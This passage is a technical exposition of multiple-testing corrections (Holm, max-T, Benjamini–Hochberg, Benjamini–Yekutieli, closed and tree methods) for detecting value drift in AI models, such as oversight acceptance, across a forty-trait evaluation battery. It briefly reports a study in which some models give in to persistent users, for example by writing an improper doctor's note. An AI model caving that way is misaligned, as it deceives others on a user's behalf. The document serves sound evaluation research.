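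If the update changed nothing, the real labels are no different from a random set of swaps, so the largest real statistic passes the threshold about 5% of the time. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed this approach. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) defines an equivalent form that records the smallest p-value after each shuffle instead of the largest statistic.

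The gain arises because correlated statistics tend to rise and fall together, so the largest of the forty is usually smaller than it would be if they were independent. If the statistics were normally distributed, the threshold would correspond to a p-value of about 0.0013 with independent statistics, about 0.0021 with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and about 0.0055 with a correlation of 0.8. At a correlation of 0.8, the method would also flag the oversight trait, whose p-value is 0.0024.

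A step-down version repeats the calculation without the traits already flagged, much as Holm's method does. Westfall and Young's version assumes that the unchanged traits behave the same way whether or not others have drifted. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf later developed a version that doesn't need this assumption. Hemerik explains that swapping labels requires the differences to be independent and symmetric around their mean.

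Max-T offers almost no advantage over Bonferroni when each trait has its own questions. The evaluator swaps labels independently for each trait, so the shuffled statistics are independent and the threshold ends up close to Bonferroni's. Max-T helps when several traits are scored on the same material, for example when a scoring model rates each conversation for honesty, deference and acceptance of oversight. The evaluator then swaps the labels of whole conversations, which preserves the correlation between the trait scores.

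### How the corrections compare in simulations

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested these corrections while developing evalstats, a software library for analysing AI evaluations. Each simulation compared every pair among 3 to 20 models or prompts, tested on the same set of 15 to 1,000 questions. The familywise error rate below is from simulations with no real differences. Power is the share of simulations with a real difference in which the method separated the best model or prompt from all the others.

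| Method | FWER, pass/fail scores | Power | FWER, continuous scores | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Hochberg | 2.3% | 22.0% | 3.2% | 40.6% |
| Max-T, one step | 3.5% | 21.9% | 4.0% | 40.4% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |

Moving from Bonferroni to the best method gains only about two percentage points of power, and Hochberg gains 0.1 over Holm. Pairwise comparisons also favour the permutation methods, because two comparisons that share a model are correlated. The methods would probably differ even less on a value battery with separate questions for each trait.

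The permutation methods can fail with few questions. On real pass/fail benchmark data with ten questions, Romano–Wolf's error rate was 7.8%. Arawjo recommends the method for 30 or more questions, unless any group has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome. Value batteries will often have groups with fewer than five. In Kaplan's study, Qwen with reasoning on gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest prompts, so 30 single answers would include only one or two that were not aligned. In these cases Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, a refinement of Holm that uses the logical links between pairwise comparisons. Traits have no such links, so Shaffer's procedure is the same as Holm for a value battery.

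Arawjo also shows that a correction can do little to fix unreliable intervals. One demonstration compared eight prompts for sorting customer-support messages on 20 messages, which gave 28 pairs of prompts. Even after the bootstrap intervals were widened to allow for all 28 comparisons, at least one missed the true difference about 90% of the time. With a method better suited to small pass/fail samples, that happened 0.6% of the time.

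### False flags from an AI judge

A larger error can come from the model that scores the answers. Arawjo simulated AI judges with various biases and found that ordinary tests on their scores gave false positives about 15% of the time, averaged over the simulations, instead of 5%. Checking that the judge agrees with people did not solve the problem. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because such a judge adds little random noise, so even a small consistent bias looks significant.

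One example used 860 student essays on four topics. Trained human raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.47). A panel of six AI judges agreed reasonably well with the human scores, but their ratings differed significantly between topics overall (p = 0.00019). Three of the six pairs of topics still differed significantly after Holm's correction, with a smallest p-value of 0.0003. The correction worked as designed, but the judges rated some topics more generously than others.

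Using the same judge before and after an update doesn't cancel its bias if the update changes something the judge responds to. If a judge prefers long answers and an update makes answers longer, several traits may seem to improve together. The same bias can hide a real change if it shifts scores in the opposite direction.

Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference. People score a random sample of the answers, the evaluator uses the sample to estimate the judge's bias, and the test allows for both the bias and the uncertainty in that estimate. In the essay example, this raised the overall p-value to 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples of human-scored essays, and 3.7% of the repeats produced a false finding.

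The method requires many human labels for a value battery. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per condition, which comes to 2,400 for forty traits and two versions. If a trait has only 30 questions with one answer each, people would have to label every answer, which would make the judge unnecessary.

### When one false flag is too many

If a developer rolls back an update whenever the battery flags a trait, they would roll back about 87% of updates that changed nothing, assuming independent tests and no correction. The Holm correction lowers this to at most 5%.

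Limiting the share of false flags with BH gives the same protection against any false flag when no trait has drifted, but not when some have. For example, an update might shift many political stances in ways the developer accepts but leave the oversight trait unchanged. BH's threshold loosens as true flags accumulate, so the political shifts make a false oversight flag more likely. Holm keeps the chance of any false flag at or below 5% however many other traits have drifted, which matters if a flag on oversight alone would trigger a rollback.

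Controlling the chance of any false flag makes the tests miss more real drift. In the earlier example, ten of the forty traits have drifted, and each test has 80% power at the uncorrected 5% threshold.

| Threshold | True flags expected | Missed drifts expected | False flags expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, uncorrected | 8.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.00125, Bonferroni | 3.4 | 6.6 | 0.04 |

Bonferroni avoids about 1.5 false flags but misses 4.6 more real drifts, and Holm does only slightly better. That trade is reasonable if every flag leads to a rollback, but poor if a flag only leads someone to read a few dozen answers. It is also poor when missing a loss of oversight would do more harm than delaying a good update. In that case, the developer should ask more questions about the critical traits or accept a higher error rate for them.

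A developer can also tolerate one false flag and limit the chance of two or more. Doubling the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0025 keeps that chance at or below 5%, however the tests are related, because the expected number of false flags is then at most 0.1 and the chance of two or more can't exceed half of that. In the forty-trait example, this rule flags four traits, including the oversight trait with a p-value of 0.0024. The chance of at least one false flag can be as high as 10%, so the rule suits a developer who investigates a single flag and rolls back only after two.

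## Controlling the share of flags that are false

An evaluator who only needs a list of traits to investigate can control the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It limits the FDR to a target α that the evaluator sets in advance:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
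2. Compare the kth smallest with kα/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Flag that trait and every trait with a smaller p-value.

The first threshold equals Bonferroni's, and the last equals α. The table shows BH applied to the forty-trait example with a 5% target.

| Rank | Group | p-value | BH threshold | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Social and political stance | 0.0002 | 0.00125 | 0.008 |
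| 2 | Social and political stance | 0.0011 | 0.0025 | 0.017 |
| 3 | Social and political stance | 0.0013 | 0.00375 | 0.017 |
| 4 | Oversight acceptance | 0.0024 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| 5 | Social and political stance | 0.0065 | 0.00625 | 0.047 |
| 6 | Deference to the user | 0.0071 | 0.0075 | 0.047 |
| 7 | Oversight acceptance | 0.0085 | 0.00875 | 0.049 |
| 8 | Oversight acceptance | 0.016 | 0.01 | 0.080 |
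| 9 | Oversight acceptance | 0.0195 | 0.01125 | 0.087 |
| 10 | Deference to the user | 0.031 | 0.0125 | 0.124 |
| 11 | Fairness | 0.043 | 0.01375 | 0.156 |
| 12 | Care for others | 0.048 | 0.015 | 0.160 |

BH flags seven traits and Holm flags three. The fifth p-value, 0.0065, is above its threshold of 0.00625, but BH flags that trait anyway because the seventh p-value meets its threshold.

BH picks the longest list of flags whose estimated false share stays within the target. If an evaluator flags every trait with a p-value up to a cutoff t, the unchanged traits produce at most 40t false flags on average, so dividing 40t by the number of flags gives a rough estimate of the false share. With a cutoff of 0.0065, the estimate is 0.26 false flags out of five, or 5.2%. With 0.0085, it is 0.34 out of seven, or 4.9%.

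The adjusted p-value is the smallest target at which BH would flag the trait. To calculate it, the evaluator multiplies each p-value by m/k, then replaces each result with the smallest one at the same rank or any later rank. For the fifth trait, 0.0065 × 40/5 is 0.052, but the sixth gives 0.047, so the fifth trait's adjusted p-value is also 0.047. With a 10% target, BH would flag nine traits, including all four oversight traits with p-values below 0.05.

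Three of the seven flags have adjusted p-values between 0.047 and 0.049, so they barely pass. If the sixth and seventh p-values were 0.0076 and 0.0090, BH would flag only four traits. Random shuffling alone could change the p-values that much, because a permutation p-value of 0.0085 from 10,000 shuffles has a standard error of about 0.0009. An evaluator with p-values this close to their thresholds should run a million shuffles.

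In the earlier power example, ten of the forty traits had drifted. If the tests are independent, BH finds about five of those drifts, with roughly 0.2 false flags. Testing without correction finds eight of the drifts, and Bonferroni finds 3.4.

### Why BH works when tests are independent

*The false discovery rate (FDR) of multiple tests* (Benditkis, Heesen and Janssen, 2015) shows that the proof is short enough for a lecture. One version considers each unchanged trait separately. If BH raises R flags and unchanged trait i is one of them, it adds 1/R to the false share. Otherwise it adds nothing.

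Let Rᵢ be the number of flags BH would raise if trait i had a p-value of zero and every other p-value stayed the same. Lowering the p-value of a trait that BH already flags doesn't change the number of flags. So BH flags trait i exactly when pᵢ ≤ αRᵢ/m, and it then raises Rᵢ flags in total.

Rᵢ depends only on the other traits. If the tests are independent, it therefore carries no information about pᵢ, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of flagging trait i is αRᵢ/m, and its average contribution to the false share is

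αRᵢ/m × 1/Rᵢ = α/m.

The length of the list cancels out. Adding up the contributions of the m₀ unchanged traits gives

FDR = αm₀/m ≤ α.

With a 5% target and thirty unchanged traits out of forty, the FDR is 3.75%.

If nothing has drifted, m₀ equals m and the FDR is exactly 5%. Every flag is then false, so the familywise error rate is also 5%, and BH raises at least one flag after 5% of updates that changed nothing.

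### What a 5% target does not guarantee

The FDR is an average over repetitions of the whole battery, so the share of false flags in a single report can be much higher. When nothing has drifted, 95% of reports contain no flags and the other 5% contain only false ones. When ten of the forty traits have drifted, as in the power example, about four in five reports contain no false flags. In the rest, about a fifth of the flags are false on average. A report with seven flags can't have a false share of 5%, because the possible values are 0, 14%, 29% and so on.

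The target also doesn't give the probability that a particular flag is false. The second oversight flag's adjusted p-value of 0.049 doesn't mean it has a 4.9% chance of being false. The adjusted p-value depends on the whole list of seven, and the last flags to qualify are usually more doubtful than the first. Estimating the probability for one trait requires the local false discovery rate, which depends on a model of how often traits drift and by how much.

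The guarantee also doesn't carry over to part of the list. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* that shortening a BH list after seeing the data can break FDR control, even if the researcher keeps only the smallest p-values. Suppose an update causes unmistakable drift in twenty traits and leaves the other twenty unchanged, including all ten safety-critical ones. If the tests are independent, BH's overall FDR is 2.5%. But the twenty true flags raise the p-value threshold to about 0.026, so there is about a 24% chance of at least one flag on a safety-critical trait. Any such flag would be false, so an evaluator who reports only the safety flags has an FDR of about 24%.

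### Traits that trade off

The proof requires independence so that Rᵢ gives no information about pᵢ. In 2001 Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli extended the proof to a form of positive dependence. This condition is similar to the one Hochberg's procedure needs, but it covers drifted traits as well as unchanged ones.

Traits that trade off can violate this condition, and centring the scores can have a similar effect. An evaluator may subtract a model's average score over all traits from each trait's score, to remove a general tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. The centred scores add up to zero, so when one is higher, the others must be lower in total. If all m centred scores have the same variance, their average correlation is −1/(m − 1), even if the original scores were positively correlated. That is only −0.026 for forty traits, but −0.25 for five.

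Centring also changes what the test measures. If ten of forty traits rise by four points, the model's average rises by one point, and the thirty unchanged traits each appear to fall by one. With enough questions, an evaluator would flag all thirty. No multiple testing correction can prevent this, because the centred scores really have changed.

Benjamini and Yekutieli also found a correction that works under any dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (BY) divides every BH threshold by

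h(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

For forty traits, h(m) is 4.28, so BY with a 5% target is the same as BH with a target of about 1.2%.

Parikh (2026) used BY in *Conduct Under Pressure*, a study of how 60 models from 13 companies respond when a user keeps pushing. In one scene the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54, in another they ask for a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take, and in a third they want encouragement to quit work and trade shares. Each scene has four user messages, and every model went through each scene twice. Six language models labelled the transcripts with 17 codes for how a model held its position or gave in, such as naming the user's feelings, warning of the consequences or offering an alternative. A code counted when at least three of the six applied it.

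Parikh shuffled the company labels among the models to test whether each code's frequency differed between companies. Correlations between codes ranged from −0.75 to 0.73, and 65 of the 136 pairs were negatively correlated, partly because a model that holds its position in a conversation can't also give in. Parikh concluded that the codes did not meet BH's condition and used BY, which flagged six of the 17 codes. BH would also have flagged a seventh, asking the user probing questions, whose p-value of 0.007 was above BY's seventh threshold of 0.0060.

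Negative correlations between scores are weaker evidence against BH than they appear. Parikh's test measures how much of the variation in a code's frequency is due to the company. That amount stays the same if the frequency is replaced by the share of conversations without the code, so the two measures always have the same p-value, even though their correlation is −1. The same is true of a two-sided drift test, since scoring "deference" as "independence" reverses the sign of its correlation with every other score without changing its p-value. Counting negative pairs therefore shows neither that the p-values are negatively dependent nor that BH's condition holds, so BY was a safe choice. But Holm, which also works under any dependence, would have flagged the same six codes and limited the chance of even one false flag.

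Parikh then tested 58 models on six new scenes, with the analysis registered in advance. After the same correction, four of the six codes again differed between companies: naming feelings, offering an alternative, warning the user when holding firm, and warning the user when giving in. The other two, writing the improper document and citing the model's own rules or nature, did not. The original flags for these two codes may still be correct. A model can write an improper document only when a user asks for one, which happened in three of the new scenes, and the p-value for those scenes alone was 0.077. BY limits errors due to chance in the original scenes, and a real difference in those scenes may not appear in others.

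The code that BY excluded differed strongly between companies in the new scenes, with a p-value below 0.001. The pattern changed, since Meta's models probed more than average in the first set and less in the second. But some difference between companies probably existed from the start, in which case BY missed it.

BY loses more flags in the forty-trait example, where it flags only one of the seven traits that BH flags. The smallest p-value, 0.0002, is below the first threshold of 0.00029, but the second p-value, 0.0011, is above the second threshold of 0.00058. Holm flags three traits and offers a stronger guarantee under equally weak assumptions. With forty traits, BY can flag more than Holm only if it flags at least five, so it is a poor choice when an evaluator expects few drifts.

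### How far correlation can push BH off target

BY protects against the worst possible dependence, under which BH with a 5% target could have an FDR as high as 21% for forty traits. Real test scores are unlikely to depend on each other in such a contrived way. A more realistic assumption is that the errors in the trait scores are jointly normal, with any correlations between them. For about twenty years, many statisticians believed that BH controlled the FDR for two-sided tests under this assumption, and simulations supported that belief.

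Dobriban (2026) disproved this in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, using a proof that GPT-5.6 Pro found. In the counterexample, 96% of the tested effects are zero, and a shared source of noise pushes their scores in the opposite direction from the scores of the real effects. When the noise is large, the scores of the zero effects stray further from zero. Noise in one direction also exaggerates the real effects, which loosens BH's threshold, while noise in the other direction hides them, so false flags make up more of the list. With a target of 1% and enough tests, the FDR is above 1.04%.

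That excess is tiny, but the false share varies widely around its average. Dividing the terms in Dobriban's calculation by their probabilities gives a lower bound on the false share at different levels of shared noise. The bound is only about 0.6% when the noise is within one standard deviation of its average, but 39% when it is three to four standard deviations above. An evaluator whose traits share a scoring model or a server faces a similar risk that an occasional report may contain many false flags, even if the average false share is close to the target.

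*How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* by Lei (2026) constructs worse cases, again with normally distributed errors.

| BH target | Worst-case FDR, two-sided tests | Worst-case FDR, one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | at least 1.4% | at least 1.8% |
| 5% | at least 6.3% | at least 8.1% |
| 10% | at least 12.1% | at least 15.2% |

The one-sided cases require negative correlations between unchanged and drifted traits, but the two-sided ones work even when all correlations are positive. The worst-case FDR is at least as high as these figures and might be higher. As the target approaches zero, the ratio of the worst-case FDR to the target grows without limit, although very slowly. Lei proved that the constructions are essentially the worst possible for very small targets when all the correlation comes from one shared factor, and conjectures that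 the same is true of other correlation patterns.

Ordinary correlations seem to do much less damage. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, simulated 200 tests with a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 between every pair and real effects in 10% to 90% of the tests. BH's FDR stayed within its 5% target in every case, for both one-sided and two-sided tests. The simulations did not include negative correlations or the opposing movements in Dobriban's example, so they show only that strong correlation alone need not be a problem.

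For a list of traits to investigate, BH with two-sided tests is therefore a better choice than BY. The largest known excess over a 5% target is 1.3 percentage points, in a design built to produce it. Using BY to avoid that risk would lose six of the seven flags in the forty-trait example. BH is harder to defend for one-sided tests of traits that trade off against each other, where the known excess is 3.1 points. If an evaluator needs a strict guarantee for those tests, Holm is usually preferable unless many traits are likely to have drifted.

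### Estimating how many traits have not changed

BH is stricter than necessary when many traits have drifted, because its FDR under independence is απ₀, where π₀ = m₀/m is the share of traits that are unchanged. If half the traits were known to be unchanged, the evaluator could double every threshold and still meet the target of α. John Storey's method estimates π₀ from the large p-values.

Traits that have drifted seldom have large p-values, so most p-values above some cutoff λ come from unchanged traits. A proportion 1 − λ of the unchanged traits should fall in that range. Storey's estimate is

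π̂₀ = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ)m).

Suppose thirty of forty traits are unchanged and λ is 0.5. About fifteen p-values will exceed 0.5, so the estimate is 16/20, or 0.8. The evaluator then runs BH with thresholds of kα/(π̂₀m), which are 25% higher than the standard ones. The extra 1 in the formula makes the estimate slightly too high, which helps keep the FDR within the target.

The method can also reduce the number of flags. In the forty-trait example, 28 p-values exceed 0.30. With λ = 0.3, the estimated share of unchanged traits is 29/28, or 1.04, although the true share cannot exceed one. This estimate lowers the thresholds by about 3%, and the seventh falls from 0.00875 to 0.00845. The oversight trait with a p-value of 0.0085 no longer passes, leaving six flags. This happens partly because the example has no p-values between 0.05 and 0.30, but estimates above one also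 occur in real data when few traits have drifted.

Correlation is a more serious problem. The proof for Storey's method assumes independent tests, and Goeman notes that no method of this kind has a proof under the positive dependence that BH allows. Suppose none of the forty traits has changed and their tests are perfectly correlated, so all have the same p-value. Half the time that p-value is below 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the estimate then falls to 1/20, the last threshold rises to 0.05/0.05 = 1, and the method flags all forty traits. Its FDR is therefore 50%, compared with 5% for BH. Real correlations are weaker, but evaluators should not use Storey's method when many traits share a source of noise.

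### Closed versions of BH and BY

Two newer methods gain power without estimating the unchanged share. Both adapt closed testing, which checks every combination of traits, to the FDR. Let R now stand for a proposed list of flags and S for any set of traits. If the traits in S were exactly the unchanged ones, the false share of the list would be |R ∩ S|/|R|, the fraction of its flags that are in S. The evaluator calculates an e-value for each S, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one if the traits in S are the unchanged ones. The list is acceptable if

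|R ∩ S|/|R| ≤ α × e(S) for every S.

One of these sets contains exactly the traits that have not changed. For that set, the left side is the list's actual false share, and the right side is at most α on average, so the FDR is at most α. Xu and colleagues proved that every method of controlling the FDR can be written in this form, so improving a method means finding better e-values.

Goeman used this approach to build closed BH, which never flags fewer traits than BH and is valid under the same positive dependence. When some p-values are far below their thresholds, closed BH makes it easier to flag traits further down the list. The gain is largest when many traits have drifted. With forty traits, closed BH adds almost nothing when BH flags six or fewer.

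Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to BY. Their closed BY is valid under any dependence between the tests and never flags fewer traits than the original BY. The table compares the four methods on the forty-trait example and on 34 comparisons from NAEP, an American school-testing programme whose data statisticians often use as a test case.

| Method | NAEP, 5% target | NAEP, 10% | Forty traits, 5% | Forty traits, 10% |
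|---|---|---|---|---|
| BH | 11 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Closed BH | 12 | 15 | 7 | 9 |
| BY | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Closed BY | 8 | 11 | 1 | 4 |

At 10%, closed BY flags one more trait than BY, the oversight trait, which has a p-value of 0.0024. BY narrowly fails to flag it because its fourth threshold for forty traits is 0.0023. Closed BY calculates an e-value for each set S of traits as if S were the whole family. Each trait in S gets a credit of 1/n, where n is the first rank at which its p-value would pass BY's threshold for a family the size of S, or no credit if there is no such rank. For each S, the total credit must be at least the share of the list that lies in S.

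A set that contains this oversight trait but none of the three traits with smaller p-values has at most 37 members, and BY's fourth threshold for 37 traits is 0.0026. The oversight trait therefore gets a credit of at least a quarter, which is enough for its share of a four-trait list. Sets that contain more of the four flagged traits also get enough credit.

The two closed methods differ in what the evaluator can change after seeing the results. Goeman calls the freedom to change the list of flagged traits under closed BH "essentially negligible". The evaluator can sometimes swap one flagged trait for another with a similar p-value, but the list must stay the same length. The evaluator can't return to the shorter BH list either, so they have to choose between BH and closed BH before seeing the results.

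With closed BY, the evaluator can choose any list that satisfies the condition, including the original BY list. At a 10% target in the forty-trait example, the evaluator can report all four traits, the three political ones, or only the one with the smallest p-value. The oversight trait can be reported only in the list of four. If reported alone, it would be the whole list and so would need a credit of one in every set that contains it, but in some sets its credit is only a quarter.

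The evaluator can also switch to familywise control after seeing the results, by reporting only the traits that would each be acceptable as a one-trait list. Xu and colleagues proved that the chance of any false flag among these traits is at most α. In the example, only the trait with the smallest p-value qualifies. The evaluator still has to fix the target in advance, because closed BY uses it to calculate the e-values, so the evaluator can't raise it from 5% to 10% after a disappointing result.

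At a 10% target, Holm flags the same four traits as closed BY, but the evaluator may report any part of Holm's list, including the oversight trait alone. This is safe because if the full list contains no false flags, no part of it does either. An FDR method can't allow this without becoming as strict as a familywise one. As Xu and colleagues explain, if every possible selection from a list has to keep the FDR guarantee, the method must also control the chance of any false flag in the whole list.

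## Testing values in groups or in a fixed order

BH treats the forty traits as one unordered list, but they belong to eight groups, two of which matter more for safety. An evaluator can test whole groups before single traits, or test the most important traits first. The evaluator must choose the groups or the order before seeing the results.

### Arranging traits in a tree

In a tree of tests, the whole battery is the root, the groups are the branches and the individual traits are the leaves. As in closed testing, the null hypothesis for a group is that none of its traits has changed. So if one trait has drifted, the null hypotheses for its group and for the whole battery are false too.

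One existing way to group values comes from psychology. In 1992, Shalom Schwartz described ten basic human values, such as benevolence, achievement and tradition, and sorted them into four broader groups: concern for others, self-interest, openness to change, and conservation. He arranged the ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. A tree can represent the groups but not the circle, so hedonism, which lies on the border between openness and self-interest, has to go in one group or the other.

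Developers can also group values by which ones tend to occur together in a model's own answers. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) starts from 3,307 values that earlier research had found in conversations with Claude. The researchers merged similar values by hand, leaving 339. Claude then labelled each value as present or absent in 309,815 conversations, drawn equally from three models and twenty languages. The researchers used the values that tended to occur together to calculate four axes: deference against caution, warmth against rigour, depth against brevity, and candour against execution. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the average position moved 0.33 standard deviations from deference towards caution.

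Four axes are much easier to follow than 3,307 values, but they capture only 15% of the variation. On each axis, roughly 250 to 280 of the 339 values contribute less than the average value. A safety-critical value that seldom comes up in ordinary conversation could change a great deal without moving any axis much. The axes also overlap. Transparency counts towards both rigour and candour, so a change in transparency would move both. An evaluator who wants to arrange the values in a tree has to assign each one to a single group.

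### Groups learned from the results

Anthropic calculated the axes from the same conversations it used to compare the models. That probably did little harm, because the method identified values that occur together rather than values that differ between models. Based on the three models' average positions, differences between models account for only about 3% of the variance on the deference axis.

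Grouping traits by their apparent drift is much riskier. Suppose none of the forty traits has changed, and an evaluator puts the trait with the smallest p-value in a group by itself and divides the other 39 among seven groups. BH across eight groups compares the smallest group p-value with 0.05/8 = 0.00625. If the tests are independent, the smallest of forty p-values falls below this threshold about 22% of the time. The evaluator would report a false alarm at least that often, instead of the intended 5% of the time.

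An evaluator can avoid this by learning the groups from older releases or other models. The same reasoning applies to dropping traits before the tests. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) tested whether a genetic variant was associated with thousands of diagnoses, after removing the diagnoses with fewer than 50 cases. That step needed no correction because it did not use the genetic data. In a battery, an evaluator could drop traits with too few usable answers, provided the rule does not depend on which version gave the answers.

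Learned groups also make releases harder to compare. If an evaluator recalculates the axes for each release, a model's position can change because the axes have moved.

### What a group average hides

The simplest way to test a group is to average its trait scores and test the average. This works well when all the traits move slightly in the same direction. But it can miss a large change in one or two traits, as Kaplan's overall score did, and opposite changes can cancel out.

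Simes's test avoids the cancellation by combining p-values instead of scores. For a group of n traits, the evaluator multiplies the jth smallest p-value by n/j, for each j from 1 to n, and takes the smallest result as the group's p-value. Fisher's test, another common choice, multiplies the p-values and compares the product with what chance would produce. The table gives each test's p-value for a group of five independent traits with equal standard errors. Traits not mentioned in a row show no change.

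| Observed change | Test of the average | Simes | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait moves by 3.5 standard errors | 0.12 | 0.0023 | 0.12 |
| Two traits move by 3.5 in opposite directions | 1 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 |
| All five move by 1.5 in the same direction | 0.0008 | 0.13 | 0.028 |

Simes is the best of the three at finding a single drifted trait and the worst at finding a slight shift in all five. It also tolerates correlated traits better than Fisher's test, which assumes independence. Simes is the better default for a safety-critical group, where one changed trait may cause harm. An evaluator who expects broad, slight shifts could also plan a test of the average and count it as an extra test.

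Drug trials face a similar problem when they combine several outcomes, such as heart attack, stroke and death, into one. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, warns that a favourable combined result can conceal harm on the most important outcome. It tells companies to always examine each outcome separately as well. They need no correction if they do this only to understand the combined result, but they need one to claim an effect on a particular outcome.

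### Testing groups, then the traits inside them

Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, showed how to test traits inside groups that the evaluator has selected from the same data. With Simes's test and BH, the procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate a Simes p-value for each of the m groups.
2. Apply BH to the m group p-values with a 5% target, and let R be the number of groups selected.
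3. Inside each selected group, apply BH to the traits with a target of 5% × R/m.

The table shows the first two steps for the forty-trait example.

| Group | Simes p-value | BH threshold | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and political stance | 0.001 | 0.00625 | Yes |
| Oversight acceptance | 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Deference to the user | 0.0355 | 0.01875 | No |
| Fairness | 0.215 | 0.025 | No |
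| Care for others | 0.24 | 0.03125 | No |
| Harm refusal, tradition, achievement | above 0.30 | 0.0375 to 0.05 | No |

The oversight group's p-value is 0.012, which comes from its strongest trait (0.0024 × 5/1). With two of eight groups selected, the target inside each is 0.05 × 2/8 = 0.0125, and the five thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125. Four stance traits pass, as does the oversight trait at 0.0024. The next oversight trait, at 0.0085, is above its threshold of 0.005.

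The procedure flags five traits, compared with seven for BH on the whole list. It misses the second oversight trait and a deference trait with a p-value of 0.0071, whose group contained too little other evidence. The oversight result is fragile. If that group's smallest p-value were 0.0026, its Simes p-value would be 0.013 and the group would narrowly miss selection. The target inside the stance group would then fall to 0.00625 and only three stance traits would pass, so a small change in one oversight p-value would also remove a political flag.

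### Why the inner target has to be lower

Without the reduction, the evaluator would use a 5% target inside the two selected groups and flag eight traits, including four on oversight. But the evaluator selected those groups partly because of the same p-values it is now testing again. Benjamini and Bogomolov calculate the effect of this reuse when no trait has changed. In their example, the evaluator selects every group containing a p-value below 0.05, then applies Bonferroni at 5% inside each one. With 100 groups of two, about 51% of the selected groups contain a false flag on average. With eight groups of five, their formula gives 19%.

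The proof that the lower target works resembles the proof for BH. Suppose the groups are independent and the evaluator selects R of the m groups. The expected false share inside each selected group is at most 5% × R/m. Each selected group has weight 1/R in the average over selected groups, so it contributes at most 5%/m, and the contributions of all m groups add up to at most 5%. Benjamini and Bogomolov also proved the result for BH when the p-values are positively dependent. Groups of values that trade off, like those on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, may violate that condition.

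The method controls the average of the groups' false shares, which can differ greatly from the false share of the whole list. In one of Benjamini and Bogomolov's examples, 36 groups have one correct flag each, and four groups have ten flags each, five of them false. The average over groups is 5%, but 20 of the 76 flags are false, or 26%. The average can also be higher than the false share of the whole list. If the single oversight flag in the forty-trait example is false, the false share is 100% for oversight and 0% for stance, which averages 50%, although only one of the five flags is false.

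This gives more weight to false flags in groups where little has changed. In the earlier case of twenty unmistakable drifts, none in a safety trait, BH on the whole list had about a 24% chance of a false safety flag. The grouped procedure lowers that chance to about 6% if the drifted traits fill four of the eight groups and the tests are independent. An evaluator who will report results by group has good reason to accept fewer flags in return.

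### Deeper trees and other error rates

A battery may have more than two levels, for example if oversight acceptance splits into correction and shutdown. *Hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to any number of levels. Its procedure, TreeBH, multiplies the target by the share of branches selected at each level above the traits. If the evaluator selects two of eight groups and then one of the two subgroups in a selected group, the target for the traits in that subgroup is 5% × 2/8 × 1/2, or 0.625%. When the evaluator uses Simes's test throughout with the same target at every level, each selected group contains at least one flag, so the oversight group in the forty-trait example could not pass the first stage without a trait passing the second.

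Yekutieli's older method, from *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate-Controlling Methodology* (2008), applies BH with the same target at every level and tests only the branches of groups already selected. *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) lists three error rates that Yekutieli defined: the FDR over every finding in the tree, over one level only, and over "outer nodes", the most specific findings on each branch. If an evaluator selects the stance group and flags four traits inside it, only the four traits are outer nodes.

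Yekutieli proved that, for independent tests, the outer-node FDR is at most about 2 × depth × target, multiplied by a constant that is usually near 1 and never above 1.44. With two levels and the constant set to 1, an evaluator who wants a 5% outer-node FDR must set the target at 1.25%. In the forty-trait example, only the stance group passes, and the procedure flags all four of its traits with small p-values. *Setwise Hierarchical Variable Selection and the Generalized Linear Step-Up Procedure* (2026) argues that this bound is often too strict because it allows for the worst possible tree.

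*Incorporating Phylogenetic Information in Microbiome Differential Abundance Studies* (Bichat, Plassais and colleagues, 2020) gives a less strict version that the evaluator calculates after the tests. With a 5% target at both levels, the method would flag eight traits in the forty-trait example, and this formula would put the FDR at 8.8%. But the proof requires independence across the whole tree. A group's Simes p-value comes from the same trait p-values that the evaluator tests next, so the two levels can't be independent. Bogomolov and colleagues conclude that Yekutieli's result does not apply when every level uses the same data. The method still kept its FDR within the target in the simulations in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*. Lynch and Guo (2016) developed tree methods with proofs for some kinds of dependence.

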